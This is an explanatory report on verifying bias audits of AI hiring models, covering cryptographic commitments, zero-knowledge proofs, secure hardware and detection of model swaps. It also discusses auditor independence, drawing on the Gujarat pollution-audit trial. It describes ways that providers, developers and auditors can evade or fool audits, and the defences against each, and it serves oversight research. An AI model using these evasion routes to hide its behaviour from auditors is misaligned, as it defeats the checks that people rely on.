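3. The auditor secretly chooses 400 and fetches their answers by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading entries in a database without its owner learning which ones.
4. The auditor calculates the gap from these 400 answers and compares the check questions with their known answers.

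The auditor sees only 400 answers, so the provider reveals no more than in an ordinary audit. The auditor doesn't need access to the model's internals, and the provider doesn't have to modify the model. Fetching an answer took about a thousandth of a second from the smallest database tested and under four seconds from an eight-gigabyte one. The main extra work is running the model on 2,000 applications instead of 400, which is practical even for a large language model.

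Godinot and colleagues estimated how often an auditor with 50 check questions would catch a provider trying to hide half of its gap.

| Data and groups compared | Audit questions known to the provider | Audit questions hidden |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS defendants, by race | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card customers, by gender | 20% | 36% |
| Social media posts, by language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Hiding the questions roughly doubled the chance of detection in the harder cases. A provider who doesn't know which answers will count has to allow for an unlucky sample, and in these tests had to remove the whole gap from the candidate answers rather than half of it. The last row shows why small groups and small gaps call for caution. The gap there was under one percentage point and the smaller group made up only 8 per cent of the candidates, so a provider needed to alter very few answers whether or not the questions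 were hidden.

The protocol still depends on the check questions, because the provider knows all 2,000 candidates and could give false answers for the whole set. Only the check questions link those answers to the product that applicants encounter. The candidates must also resemble real applicants. With a language model, the auditor must allow for answers that vary by chance, or an honest provider may appear to be cheating.

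### Fixing the model before choosing the test

Answers from the right model can still mislead if the developer saw the test data in advance. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model certified at over 99 per cent accuracy on known test data could score under 30 per cent on fresh data from the same population. In a similar experiment on fairness, the demographic parity gap was close to 0 on the audit data and close to 1 on other data. Standard statistical comparisons of the training data with the audit data did not reveal the problem. Most of these experiments used decision trees, and the evidence for neural networks is preliminary.

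These models would have passed audits backed by valid cryptographic proofs, because each model met the limit on the audit data. The mistake would have been to infer that they also met it for everyone else. Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published schemes for certifying models with cryptography and found six at least partly vulnerable, often because their authors allowed public test data or did not specify when the developer would see the test data.

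Their remedy depends on the order of events:

1. The developer commits to the model.
2. The auditor draws fresh test data, independent of the model and its training data.
3. The developer proves that the committed model meets the limit on that data.

A commitment is a short code that the developer computes from the model and a random number. The code reveals nothing about the model, but the developer cannot later produce a different model that matches it. The auditor holds the code before revealing the test, so if the model changes afterwards, it will no longer match.

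The auditor also needs enough fresh data. For accuracy, let t be the highest acceptable error rate, δ a margin and n the number of test cases. The auditor passes the model if its measured error rate is at most t + δ. Two mistakes are possible: failing a model whose true error rate is at most t, and passing one whose true rate is above t + 2δ. The probability of each is at most

2e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 cases and a margin of 0.02, this is 2e⁻⁸, or about 0.0007. If the acceptable error rate is 5 per cent, the auditor passes any model that measures 7 per cent or less and can be confident that the true rate is no higher than 9 per cent. Halving the margin takes 40,000 cases. An employer with 2,000 applications a month would need five months to collect 10,000. One month's applications would give a margin of about 0.045, so the auditor could be confident only that the true rate is no higher than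 14 per cent.

In hiring, a claim about pass rates is easier to check than one about accuracy, because it is usually unknown whether rejected applicants should have been hired. Luck and colleagues show that the same procedure works for the demographic parity gap, the difference in pass rates between groups.

Test data is no longer fresh once the developer has seen much of it, so the auditor then needs new data for version 4. A public benchmark such as BBQ cannot serve as fresh data for any new model, however carefully the auditor runs it. Using new data makes repeated audits more expensive, but reusing the old data would remove the protection that fresh data provides.

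The employer can get much of the benefit without advanced cryptography. On 31 March the auditor records a digital fingerprint of version 3's file, and in April tests that file on applications that arrived after the fingerprint was recorded. Computing the fingerprint takes little computation even for a large model, because it requires only one pass through the file. Someone with access to the server can later recompute the fingerprint and check whether it matches. The employer must then trust that person, and trust that the server uses that file to process live applications.

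### Proving a result without showing the model

Developers often refuse to let an auditor see their model, and banks cannot freely hand over customers' records. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a developer could keep the committed model's weights secret while proving that its pass rates for men and women on the auditor's data differ by at most ten percentage points.

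In *ZK-SR117*, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) did this with real US mortgage applications from 2022. They divided 32,768 applications into 32 batches and proved the figures for each batch in under four seconds. The combined demographic parity gap was within 0.0029 of the value for the full held-out data. They covered one simple class of model and left neural networks for later. The title refers to the superseded bank guidance SR 11-7, but the method doesn't depend on that text.

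Uddin and colleagues also found an error that no proof would have fixed. The mortgage data used a special code for some entries, and the calculation treated the code as an ordinary number, which distorted the gap. They published their cleaning rules. A zero-knowledge proof guarantees that the arithmetic on the committed data is correct, but the auditor still has to ask where the data came from, whether it is complete and what the numbers mean.

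Proving every decision separately becomes slow for larger models. In *FAIRZK*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) describe a system, FairZK, that needs no individual decisions, only the model's weights and some summary statistics about the people the model will assess. It produced a proof for a neural network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. They estimate that an earlier method would take 343,000 seconds for a network with only 62,000 parameters.

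What FairZK proves is an upper limit on the gap, not the gap itself. For a simple model with one input, the formula is

gap ≤ L × |w × d| + 2L × |w| × r

where w is the input's weight, d is the difference between the two groups' averages, and r is the furthest anyone is from their own group's average. L is the steepest slope of the curve that turns the weighted input into a score between 0 and 1, and for the usual curve it is 0.25.

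Suppose the input is years of experience, with a weight of 0.2. Men have half a year more on average, and nobody is more than five years from their group's average. Then

gap ≤ 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.025 + 0.5 = 0.525

The true gap may well be near 0.025, but the proof guarantees only that it is no more than 0.525. For a neural network, FairZK repeats a similar calculation layer by layer. The researchers found that their limits closely track measured fairness, so they are useful for comparing models. *Certified but Private* (2026), which proposes a way to certify a different kind of property, calls limits based on such summary statistics weaker. A low limit is good evidence of fairness, but a high one may simply be inconclusive.

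The FairZK limit also applies to the difference in average scores. If the employer uses a pass mark and many applicants score close to it, a small difference in average scores can produce a large difference in pass rates. A buyer who wants to know an impact ratio would therefore get a more direct answer from the method Uddin and colleagues used.

FairZK avoids the problem of known test data because it uses no test data. But the limit it proves holds only for people who fit the summary statistics. If those statistics come from a national census and the warehouse's applicants differ from the national population, the proof may be correct but not apply to them. Someone must also make sure that the committed model is the one making decisions.

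Zero-knowledge proofs can in principle close that last gap too, if the developer attaches to each decision a proof that it came from the committed model. This is practical for a small scorecard but not yet for a large language model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that proving one run of Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, took 388 seconds. At that rate, one machine would need about nine days for March's 2,000 applications. Proving 100 decisions, chosen at random afterwards, would take about 11 hours and might be a reasonable compromise.

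Newer methods are faster. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of about 16 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, for the operations it covers, and checking a proof takes less than half a second. The lightweight method from the March paper takes only milliseconds, but each proof is about 3.4 megabytes and reveals some of the model's weights. The best public models are much larger than any of the models in these tests.

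### Running the audit on secure hardware

Secure hardware is already practical for large models. It can provide a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The chip, rather than the developer or an outside assessor, can also sign a statement of exactly which software it loaded, a step known as remote attestation. Anyone can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key.

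Schnabl and colleagues use this hardware to connect an audit to later answers. If necessary, the developer first prepares a smaller version of the model inside the protected area. The developer then loads the encrypted model, and the auditor loads the encrypted tests, so neither sees the other's material. The hardware runs the tests and signs a record linking the fingerprints of the model and the tests to the result. This record goes into a public log. When someone later uses the model, the hardware checks that the model's fingerprint matches the log before answering. The user receives a signed statement linking the question, answer, model and audit result.

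An applicant with such a statement could show a court that the model that rejected her was the audited one. The statement would not show that the rejection was fair, and it would cover only what ran inside the protected area. If the model passes an applicant but the employer's extra filter then rejects her for having been out of work for more than a year, the signature on the model's answer is still valid.

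The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1 with eight billion parameters on Amazon's secure processors, without the graphics chips (GPUs) that usually run such models. It was slow, producing 1.84 tokens (pieces of text) a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. At the paper's prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, but that figure matches the cost of ordinary processors without the protection.

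The auditor should test the version of the model that users will get. Schnabl and colleagues would let a developer audit the compressed version and offer users the full one, on the ground that one approximates the other. On a general knowledge test, the compressed model got 51.4 per cent right and the full one 58.9 per cent. Relying on the approximation is risky when auditing for bias, because a difference of a few points in scores can change who passes.

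Newer hardware has removed most of the need for compression. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same machine with the protection on and off. Well-configured systems lost about 1 to 3 per cent of their speed, including one that ran a model with 229 billion parameters on eight GPUs. Poor configuration raised the loss to between 30 and 40 per cent. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, but the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) also reports small losses, under 7 per cent for a model with eight billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion.

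Commercial services also exist. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes one from Microsoft that publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the supporting software and the system prompt, which outsiders can verify. Listing the system prompt is useful because a new prompt can change a hiring model's decisions as much as replacing the model can.

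This faster method requires trust in the chip's manufacturer. Uddin and colleagues point out that researchers have repeatedly found security flaws in such hardware, and that the auditor must also trust the manufacturer's supply chain and signing service. Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematical assumptions instead. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed, not whether the protection holds. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers so that a reader can choose which signature to believe, but a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could then expose the model or the secret tests.

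Secure hardware is probably good enough for the screening employer, because a stolen model would be only a nuisance and forging a signature would take considerable skill. But secure hardware requires the developer's cooperation, which many buyers have no way to insist on.

### Checking a service from outside

A buyer who uses a language model over the internet usually sees only the text that comes back. A seller can save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model, and a busy service may redirect requests to another model without telling anyone. A certificate based on an audit of the advertised model does not cover those answers.

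In at least one part of the market, customers sometimes get a different model from the one advertised. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial resellers that offer access to well-known models, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. They found 17 such services, whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 academic papers, and tested three closely. Of 24 model offerings, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to special questions with those of known models. Three more differed substantially from the official model. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 per cent through Google's official service and about 37 per cent through the resellers.

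The study left out official services and openly documented resellers, so these figures do not describe them. Zhang and colleagues also caution that a fingerprint match with another model supports the suspicion of a swap but does not prove it, or show that the seller meant to deceive anyone. A pass applies only to the period of the test, since the seller can change the model the next day.

Small changes are much harder to detect. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained programs to distinguish the texts of four models from those of compressed versions of the same models. The programs were right about 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Asking a model for its name did not help either, because a model can rarely report its own size or whether someone has compressed it. Cai and colleagues got more reliable results from log probabilities, which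 show the probability the model assigned to each word, but many services do not reveal them.

Tests based on text alone have since improved. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses the case in which a seller replaces only some of the answers. The auditor runs the advertised model separately and calculates how unlikely that model would be to produce each answer from the service. Honest sellers use different settings, such as how much randomness they allow, and these shift the scores of all the answers together. The method adjusts for this shift, counts the answers that are still very unlikely, and flags the service if there are more than honest settings would explain.

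On 26 services that the researchers considered honest, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent. The researchers then simulated sellers that replaced 10 per cent of answers. With 200 requests, the method caught at least 69 per cent of them in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. A check cost less than $0.16 in fees and took a few minutes on a GPU. But in one setting the method never detected sellers that took 10 per cent of their answers from the previous release of the same model. It also requires the weights of the advertised model, so nobody outside the developer can use it on a closed model such as Claude or GPT.

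*KBF* (2026) describes a test that works for closed models because it compares the suspect service with the official one. In the study, it caught all 155 swaps and wrongly rejected none of the 16 honest services. With so few honest services tested, the false alarm rate could still be as high as about 17 per cent, so a buyer should repeat the test before accusing a seller.

How often the seller swaps models affects every detection method. In *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), checking eight answers from a conversation always revealed a full replacement. Detection fell to about 79 per cent when each answer had a one-in-two chance of being replaced, and to about 35 per cent when the chance was one in four. The paper also shows that what counts as a change depends on the test. One kind identifies the model whatever its settings, which suits a buyer who wants to know which model is running. If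 the certificate specifies the settings, a more suitable test is one that detects any change in the amount of randomness.

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that a service's behaviour can also change when the seller has not replaced the model. Methods that identify a model by averaging over many answers may miss such a change. The change matters for a bias certificate even if the model's name is still correct, and so do updates that the developer announces openly.

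A signed receipt is a less demanding measure. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes that a service sign a record linking each request to its answer, so that a middleman cannot alter either without the buyer noticing. Guan states that the receipt does not prove which weights produced the answer. It would help the employer show what the service returned for a particular applicant, but not that version 3 produced it.

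The employer with a conventional screening model has an easier option than any of these, because such a model normally gives the same application the same score every time. The employer can write 300 realistic applications, record version 3's scores and resubmit them each month among the real ones. If a change to the model would alter the scores of 1 per cent of such applications, the probability that at least one of the 300 scores will differ is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. A different score gives the employer a specific question to put to the developer, although it doesn't show what changed or whether the model has become less fair.

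## Choosing and supervising the auditor

A digital fingerprint can show which version of the model an auditor tested, but not whether the auditor knew how to test it or would have reported a bad result, so the employer has to judge the auditor as well as the evidence. A good auditor is competent, has enough access to find a problem, has no reason to hide one, and has something to lose from doing poor work. The best evidence on how much the last two matter comes from a trial with pollution auditors in India.

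### A trial with pollution auditors

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required certain highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution in three seasons and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator. The regulator had to recertify every audit team every two years and could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row.

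In a two-year experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, compared this system with a different one. They left 240 factories under the old rules and changed four things for another 233, chosen at random:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit. Factories under the old rules paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which was usually less than the measurements cost.
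- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also visited some factories under the old rules. The auditors had reported particulate air pollution above the legal limit in 7 per cent of their readings, but the engineers found it in 59 per cent of theirs. The auditors had reported 73 per cent of their particulate readings as just below the limit (75 to 100 per cent of it), compared with 19 per cent of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory complied.

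The new system cut these false passes by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one. The improvement therefore did not come only from attracting more honest firms. But some false reporting continued, since 39 per cent of the auditors' particulate readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the engineers'.

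The factories also polluted less under the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came mainly from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The average effect depends partly on a few control factories with extreme readings, and it fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings.

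The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when they began paying auditors for accuracy, which suggests that this pay helped, but they did not randomise its timing. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, a factory could bribe its assigned auditor. If factories still chose their auditors, back-checks would have little effect because auditors with a reputation for leniency would still win business.

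Inspecting factories more often was less effective. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report by the same researchers for one of the trial's funders, describes a separate experiment that doubled government inspections from about two to four a year. Inspectors found more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly in the preliminary results.

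J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015. The new guidelines also require someone to double-check the auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

### What carries over to AI

A developer that hires its own auditor creates the same conflict of interest as a factory that hires its own. The conflict also arises in credit rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business to lose.

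Back-checks should be easier for the screening model than for a factory. Pollution changes from day to day, so two honest readings can differ, but two auditors who count the same March decisions must both find that 500 men and 400 women passed. The second auditor should get the records directly from the employer's system, because the first auditor may have left out a branch. If every audit had a 20 per cent chance of a back-check, an auditor who falsified ten would have an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one checked.

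A regulator could also look for suspicious patterns across many audits. If a law required an impact ratio of at least 0.8 and most published ratios fell between 0.80 and 0.82, auditors might be adjusting their figures, or developers might be adjusting their models until they just passed. Back-checks would show which was happening, as they did in Gujarat.

Other parts of the trial may not carry over to bias audits. Gujarat's rules specified which pollutants to measure and the limit for each. A bias auditor can write a flattering report by choosing a convenient measure or leaving out a group, and a back-check would still find every figure correct. Someone other than the developer therefore has to approve the measure before the audit starts.

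Gujarat's regulator also had power over factories. In the year before the trial, it had utilities cut off at least once at about a tenth of them. A more honest bias audit may change little if, as in New York City, the law attaches no consequence to a bad ratio.

Random assignment also requires enough competent auditors. In Gujarat, more auditors wanted to join the new system than it could use. An AI developer might be assigned a firm that has never tested a hiring model, so someone has to decide which firms are eligible.

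### What accreditation checks

Accreditation is one way to make that decision. Bodies that certify management systems follow a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), adds requirements for those that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001.

India's accreditation body, NABCB, reviews certification bodies' documents using a checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). The certification body lists which of its documents deals with each requirement, and NABCB's assessors record whether it complies. An accreditor's staff may also watch an audit in progress.

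The combined requirements cover all four qualities of a good auditor:

| Quality | What the standards require |
|---|---|
| Competence | Each auditor needs at least four years' work in information technology or data protection, one year's work related to AI systems, 24 hours of audit training and recent audit experience. The team as a whole must know about bias. |
| Access | Before the audit, the client must disclose any relevant information it will withhold, such as source code or raw data. If an adequate audit is impossible without it, the audit cannot go ahead until the client arranges access. |
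| Independence | The certification body may not advise its clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, or carry out their internal audits. |
| Consequences | The certification body needs insurance or a similar arrangement to cover losses caused by its own failures, in proportion to its clients' turnover. |

These rules would stop a firm from writing a developer's AI policy and certifying it a month later. They also forbid calling an internal audit an "inspection" to get around the ban. A certification body may still teach public courses if it provides only generic, publicly available information.

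The rules leave the main conflict of interest in place, because the client still chooses and pays the certification body. That body must show that commercial pressure does not compromise its impartiality, but it can attract clients by being lenient. Gujarat's auditors were certified too, and the regulator could decertify them, yet under the old system they filed false reports on a large scale.

Accreditation also does not establish whether a certified company's models are fair. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) describes lessons from a pilot that the Standards Council of Canada, an accreditation body, ran before ISO/IEC 42001 was published. One was that the standard is "intentionally general", so for riskier uses it should be combined with a sector-specific scheme that adds testable criteria and sampling rules. A hiring scheme could,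 for example, require selection rates calculated from at least 1,000 applications per group.

During a transition period of up to two years, a certification body can choose a team leader who has experience with three information security audits instead of three AI audits. This is understandable for a new standard, but a buyer has good reason to ask how many AI audits the team leader has done.

Having more accreditations does not fill these gaps. BSI (2026), a certification body, announced that it was the first to be accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 by American, British and Dutch accreditors, but all three accreditations cover only the certification of management systems.

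Accreditation is still better than no check. Sartoretto quotes Jose Costa, of the first certification body accredited in Canada, who warns about cheap offers from unaccredited certifiers. Costa has a commercial interest in this warning, but the prices in Gujarat support it. When an audit costs less than the measurements it should include, the auditor has probably skipped some of them. A buyer can ask any auditor how many days the work took and which tests it included.

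### The dispute over independence

Even basic rules about auditor independence are in dispute for audits of the largest AI companies. Illinois law requires an independent auditor, and under the White House accord the companies promised to work with one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One company might hire a firm that helped design its safety controls, or agree on a scope that excludes its main risks.

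Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would benefit from the stricter standards she recommends. But her argument does not depend on who makes it, since "independent" means little until someone defines it. She also points out that people who understand how models behave may know little about auditing company controls, and vice versa. An audit of the screening model might need one person to test it for bias and another to check whether managers acted on the results.

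The word "third-party" can also cover work that does not check the developer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes outside assessors who use a different method to test a developer's safety conclusions, and others who supply expertise or staff for the developer's own tests. A developer can reasonably hire the second kind of help, but a buyer should not mistake it for independent confirmation.

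The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has written a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that it has large gaps:

- Its employment check misses recent jobs with the developer, past consulting and pending job offers.
- Evaluators must disclose if a competitor of the developer owns them, but the standard does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them.
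- It is too lenient about ties to family, friends and colleagues.
- The evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.
- It cannot stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back.

This is one critic's interpretation, and a longer disclosure form would easily close some of the gaps. The last gap is harder to close because an evaluator with no past ties to a company can still want future work from it. Random assignment addresses this problem, since a lenient report no longer helps the evaluator get the next job from the same company.

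Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are relatively small and could come to depend financially on the companies they evaluate. If one developer provides $1 million of an assessor's $2 million annual income, an honest but unwelcome report could cost the assessor half its income. A large accounting firm could lose the same contract with little effect on its finances. A report could disclose in one line what share of the auditor's income comes from the developer.

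### Who picks and pays

CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) lists several proposals for organising outside assessments. Private auditors could check certain uses of AI, or private organisations could certify models against specific requirements. A single independent body could do all the testing, a government body could approve systems before release, or outside assessors could work inside AI companies. CDT warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". This could happen in hiring if a certificate helped a developer defend itself against complaints even though no one had compared selection rates.

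The UK has concentrated on building a market for AI assurance. *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's science and technology department (DSIT), counted more than 524 companies in this market, which together added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It predicted that the figure could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to the use of AI were removed. But independent third-party firms were a small part of the market and faced "numerous barriers to success".

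A larger market could give buyers more choice, but it would not by itself make auditors honest, and it would also make a lenient auditor easier to find. The roadmap may no longer represent current policy, since the government website now marks it as a publication of the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026.

In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a system closer to Gujarat's. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, and developers that opted in would pay fees to fund the work. Academic researchers often test models through ordinary access without being chosen by the developer, so the proposal goes too far in stating that AI safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies selected. But it is right that a developer should not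 choose its own auditor.

| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat before the trial | The factory | The factory |
| Gujarat trial | The researchers, at random | A central pool |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | The client | The client |
| White House accord | The AI company | The AI company |
| UK assurance market | The client | The client |
| Proposed US clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers that opt in |

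Developers with the most to hide could choose not to join the clearinghouse unless buyers or laws required them to. The Federation of American Scientists wants private auditors to do the technical work because, it argues, recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. But that influence could also affect which auditors a federal clearinghouse accredits. Assigning auditors at random from all those qualified would leave less room for favouritism than choosing them case by case.

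Employers could copy parts of the Gujarat system without waiting for a law. Suppose ten employers use the same screening model. Each could pay a tenth of the audit's cost into a shared fund, and together they could draw an auditor at random from a list of qualified firms. They could fix the measure and the fee in advance by contract, and pay a second firm to repeat the count at two randomly chosen employers. This would stop the developer from picking a lenient auditor, but the employers might also prefer a good result, since a bad one could help rejected applicants sue them. Neither the auditor's fee nor its chance of further work should therefore depend on the result.

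### Secrecy, cost and the shortage of auditors

Developers have a legitimate interest in secrecy, which is a good reason to control what an auditor can copy or publish but a weak reason to let the developer choose the auditor. An auditor may see trade secrets or personal data, and one assigned at random might also work for a competitor. A conflict check before the assignment could exclude such a firm. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certification body and its client to agree on safeguards for protected information, and secure hardware can let an auditor test a model without seeing its weights.

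Cost is a more serious problem for small developers. If a thorough audit costs $60,000, a developer with 200 customers can recover that by charging each $300, while one with three customers would have to charge each $20,000. Desai warns that part of the market will go unchecked if small firms cannot afford assurance, and she recommends matching the requirements to the risk. A central pool could also charge developers according to their revenue, so that small companies would not have to settle for less thorough audits.

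There may also be too few good auditors. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and discusses the argument for making it a profession. Professions such as accounting have exams and codes of conduct, and can expel members for bad work. The risk of expulsion would give individual AI auditors a reason to do good work even if their employer wanted to please a client.

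Soder, a researcher at the European think tank interface, wants the EU and its member states to fund more capacity through grants and competitions, and to consider expanding government testing. Public money could help new firms survive without depending on one or two developers. The Gujarat trial suggests that better pay can also attract auditors, but those auditors already knew how to measure pollution, while new auditors of language models would need time to learn how to test for bias.

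### Combining several auditors

Auditors can pool their results when none of them has enough data alone. Suppose 20 employers each have a few hundred applications and want to test the same language model for bias. Data protection law may prevent them from sharing the applications, but each employer's auditor can share four numbers: how many men and women it tested, and how many of each passed. The totals give the same demographic parity gap as one audit of all the applications.

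Adding up the auditors' counts is better than averaging their separate results, which can vary widely when their data differ. In one test in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026), 20 honest auditors with very uneven data estimated the same gap. Even without the highest and lowest 5 per cent, their estimates spanned 1.81 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Adding up counts is vulnerable to false reports because nobody can check another auditor's numbers. Suppose the honest auditors' counts add up to 500 passes among 1,000 men and 400 among 1,000 women. If a dishonest auditor then reports 200 invented women who all passed, the women's pass rate becomes 600/1,200 = 0.5, the same as the men's. The false report does not stand out, because an employer could really have an unusual group of applicants.

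Biswas and colleagues found that very few dishonest auditors can make a biased model appear fair. In one experiment, a language model judged whether online comments were toxic, and the true gap between comments about Christians and comments about Muslims was 23 percentage points. The model appeared fair when two dishonest auditors joined 20 honest ones and each auditor reported once. Standard methods that discard unusual results do not solve the problem, because they also discard results from honest auditors whose data differ.

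Their solution is to have the auditors report in rounds, with the same number of tests each time. An honest auditor keeps drawing from the same set of cases, so its results should stay roughly the same. A dishonest auditor that keeps adjusting its numbers to cancel out the honest reports will be less consistent. Each auditor's new report therefore receives the weight

1/(1 + S)²

where S measures how far the report departs from that auditor's own earlier reports, in standard deviations. The method checks the share of each group in the auditor's data and the pass rate of each group, and uses the largest of the three deviations.

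Suppose an auditor has so far reported that half of the women passed. If 100 women are in the next round, about 50 should pass, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. If the auditor reports 65 passes and the other two checks show smaller deviations, S is (65 − 50)/5 = 3 and the report gets a weight of 1/16. A report of 55 passes would get a weight of 1/4, so honest auditors' reports also lose some weight by chance.

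The method reduced the error in the estimated gap by up to 78 per cent on average compared with no defence. Even when 49 per cent of the auditors were dishonest, it never let a very or moderately unfair model pass as fair. Models close to the limit, whose developers have the most to gain from a small lie, remained the hardest to judge because a small change in the estimate was enough to reverse the verdict.

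The results depend on assumptions that may fail in practice. Biswas and colleagues assume that dishonest auditors work with the developer but do not coordinate with one another. A developer that had bribed three auditors could easily coordinate them itself. The check also relies on detecting changes in an auditor's reports, so an auditor who told the same lie in every round could appear consistent. Back-checks would help, because an outsider who reran a random sample of the auditor's cases would find that the reported results were false.

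## Wording the opinion and keeping it current

An honest auditor with complete records can still mislead readers by choosing the wrong words. "We counted 400 women who passed" and "in our opinion, the model met the limit" may be based on the same spreadsheet, but the auditor takes responsibility for much more in the second statement. Accountants have standard forms for these different kinds of statement, and auditors of digital services have begun to use them.

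### The forms a conclusion can take

In the most modest kind of engagement, the auditor carries out steps chosen by the client and reports the results. The External Reporting Board's *ISRS (NZ) 4400* (2021), New Zealand's version of an international standard, calls these agreed-upon procedures. The auditor gives no opinion and must state that other steps might have revealed other matters. An auditor who knows that the steps do not suit the purpose of the engagement must refuse it. But the auditor does not check whether the records are complete unless the client has asked for this.

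The usual reference for an opinion is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the IAASB, the board that sets international auditing standards. It defines two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor collects enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then states an opinion in positive form. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything found suggests a material error. The report must warn readers that this assurance is "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance. Even in a limited engagement, the auditor must investigate any sign of material error.

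Neither level corresponds to a fixed percentage, so the amount of evidence needed depends on the case. Suppose 450 of the 1,000 women had passed, giving an impact ratio of 0.9. At least 51 of those passes would have to be false for the true ratio to be below 0.8. If 51 were false, a random check of 25 passes would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false pass. With 400 passes, the ratio is exactly 0.8, and a single false pass would bring the true ratio below the limit. To give reasonable assurance on that result, an auditor has to check every record.

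Sometimes the auditor cannot give a clean conclusion at either level. The auditor may then issue a qualified conclusion, accepting the statement "except for" a particular problem, or an adverse conclusion, rejecting it. If too much evidence is missing, the auditor disclaims (gives no conclusion) or withdraws from the job.

| Form | What the auditor might write about the screening model | Evidence needed |
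|---|---|---|
| Agreed-upon procedures | "The list we received shows that 400 of 1,000 women and 500 of 1,000 men passed." | The agreed steps and nothing more |
| Limited assurance | "Nothing we found suggests that the ratio was below 0.8." | Questions to staff, a recalculation and some checks of records |
| Reasonable assurance | "In our opinion, the ratio was at least 0.8." | Proof that the list is complete, and checks thorough enough for a result this close to the limit |
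| Qualified | "Except for one small branch, whose records we could not obtain, the ratio was at least 0.8." | As above for everything outside the exception |
| Adverse | "The ratio was below 0.8, contrary to the employer's statement." | Enough to show a serious and widespread error |
| Disclaimer | "Half the records are missing, so we give no conclusion." | An explanation of what is missing |

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

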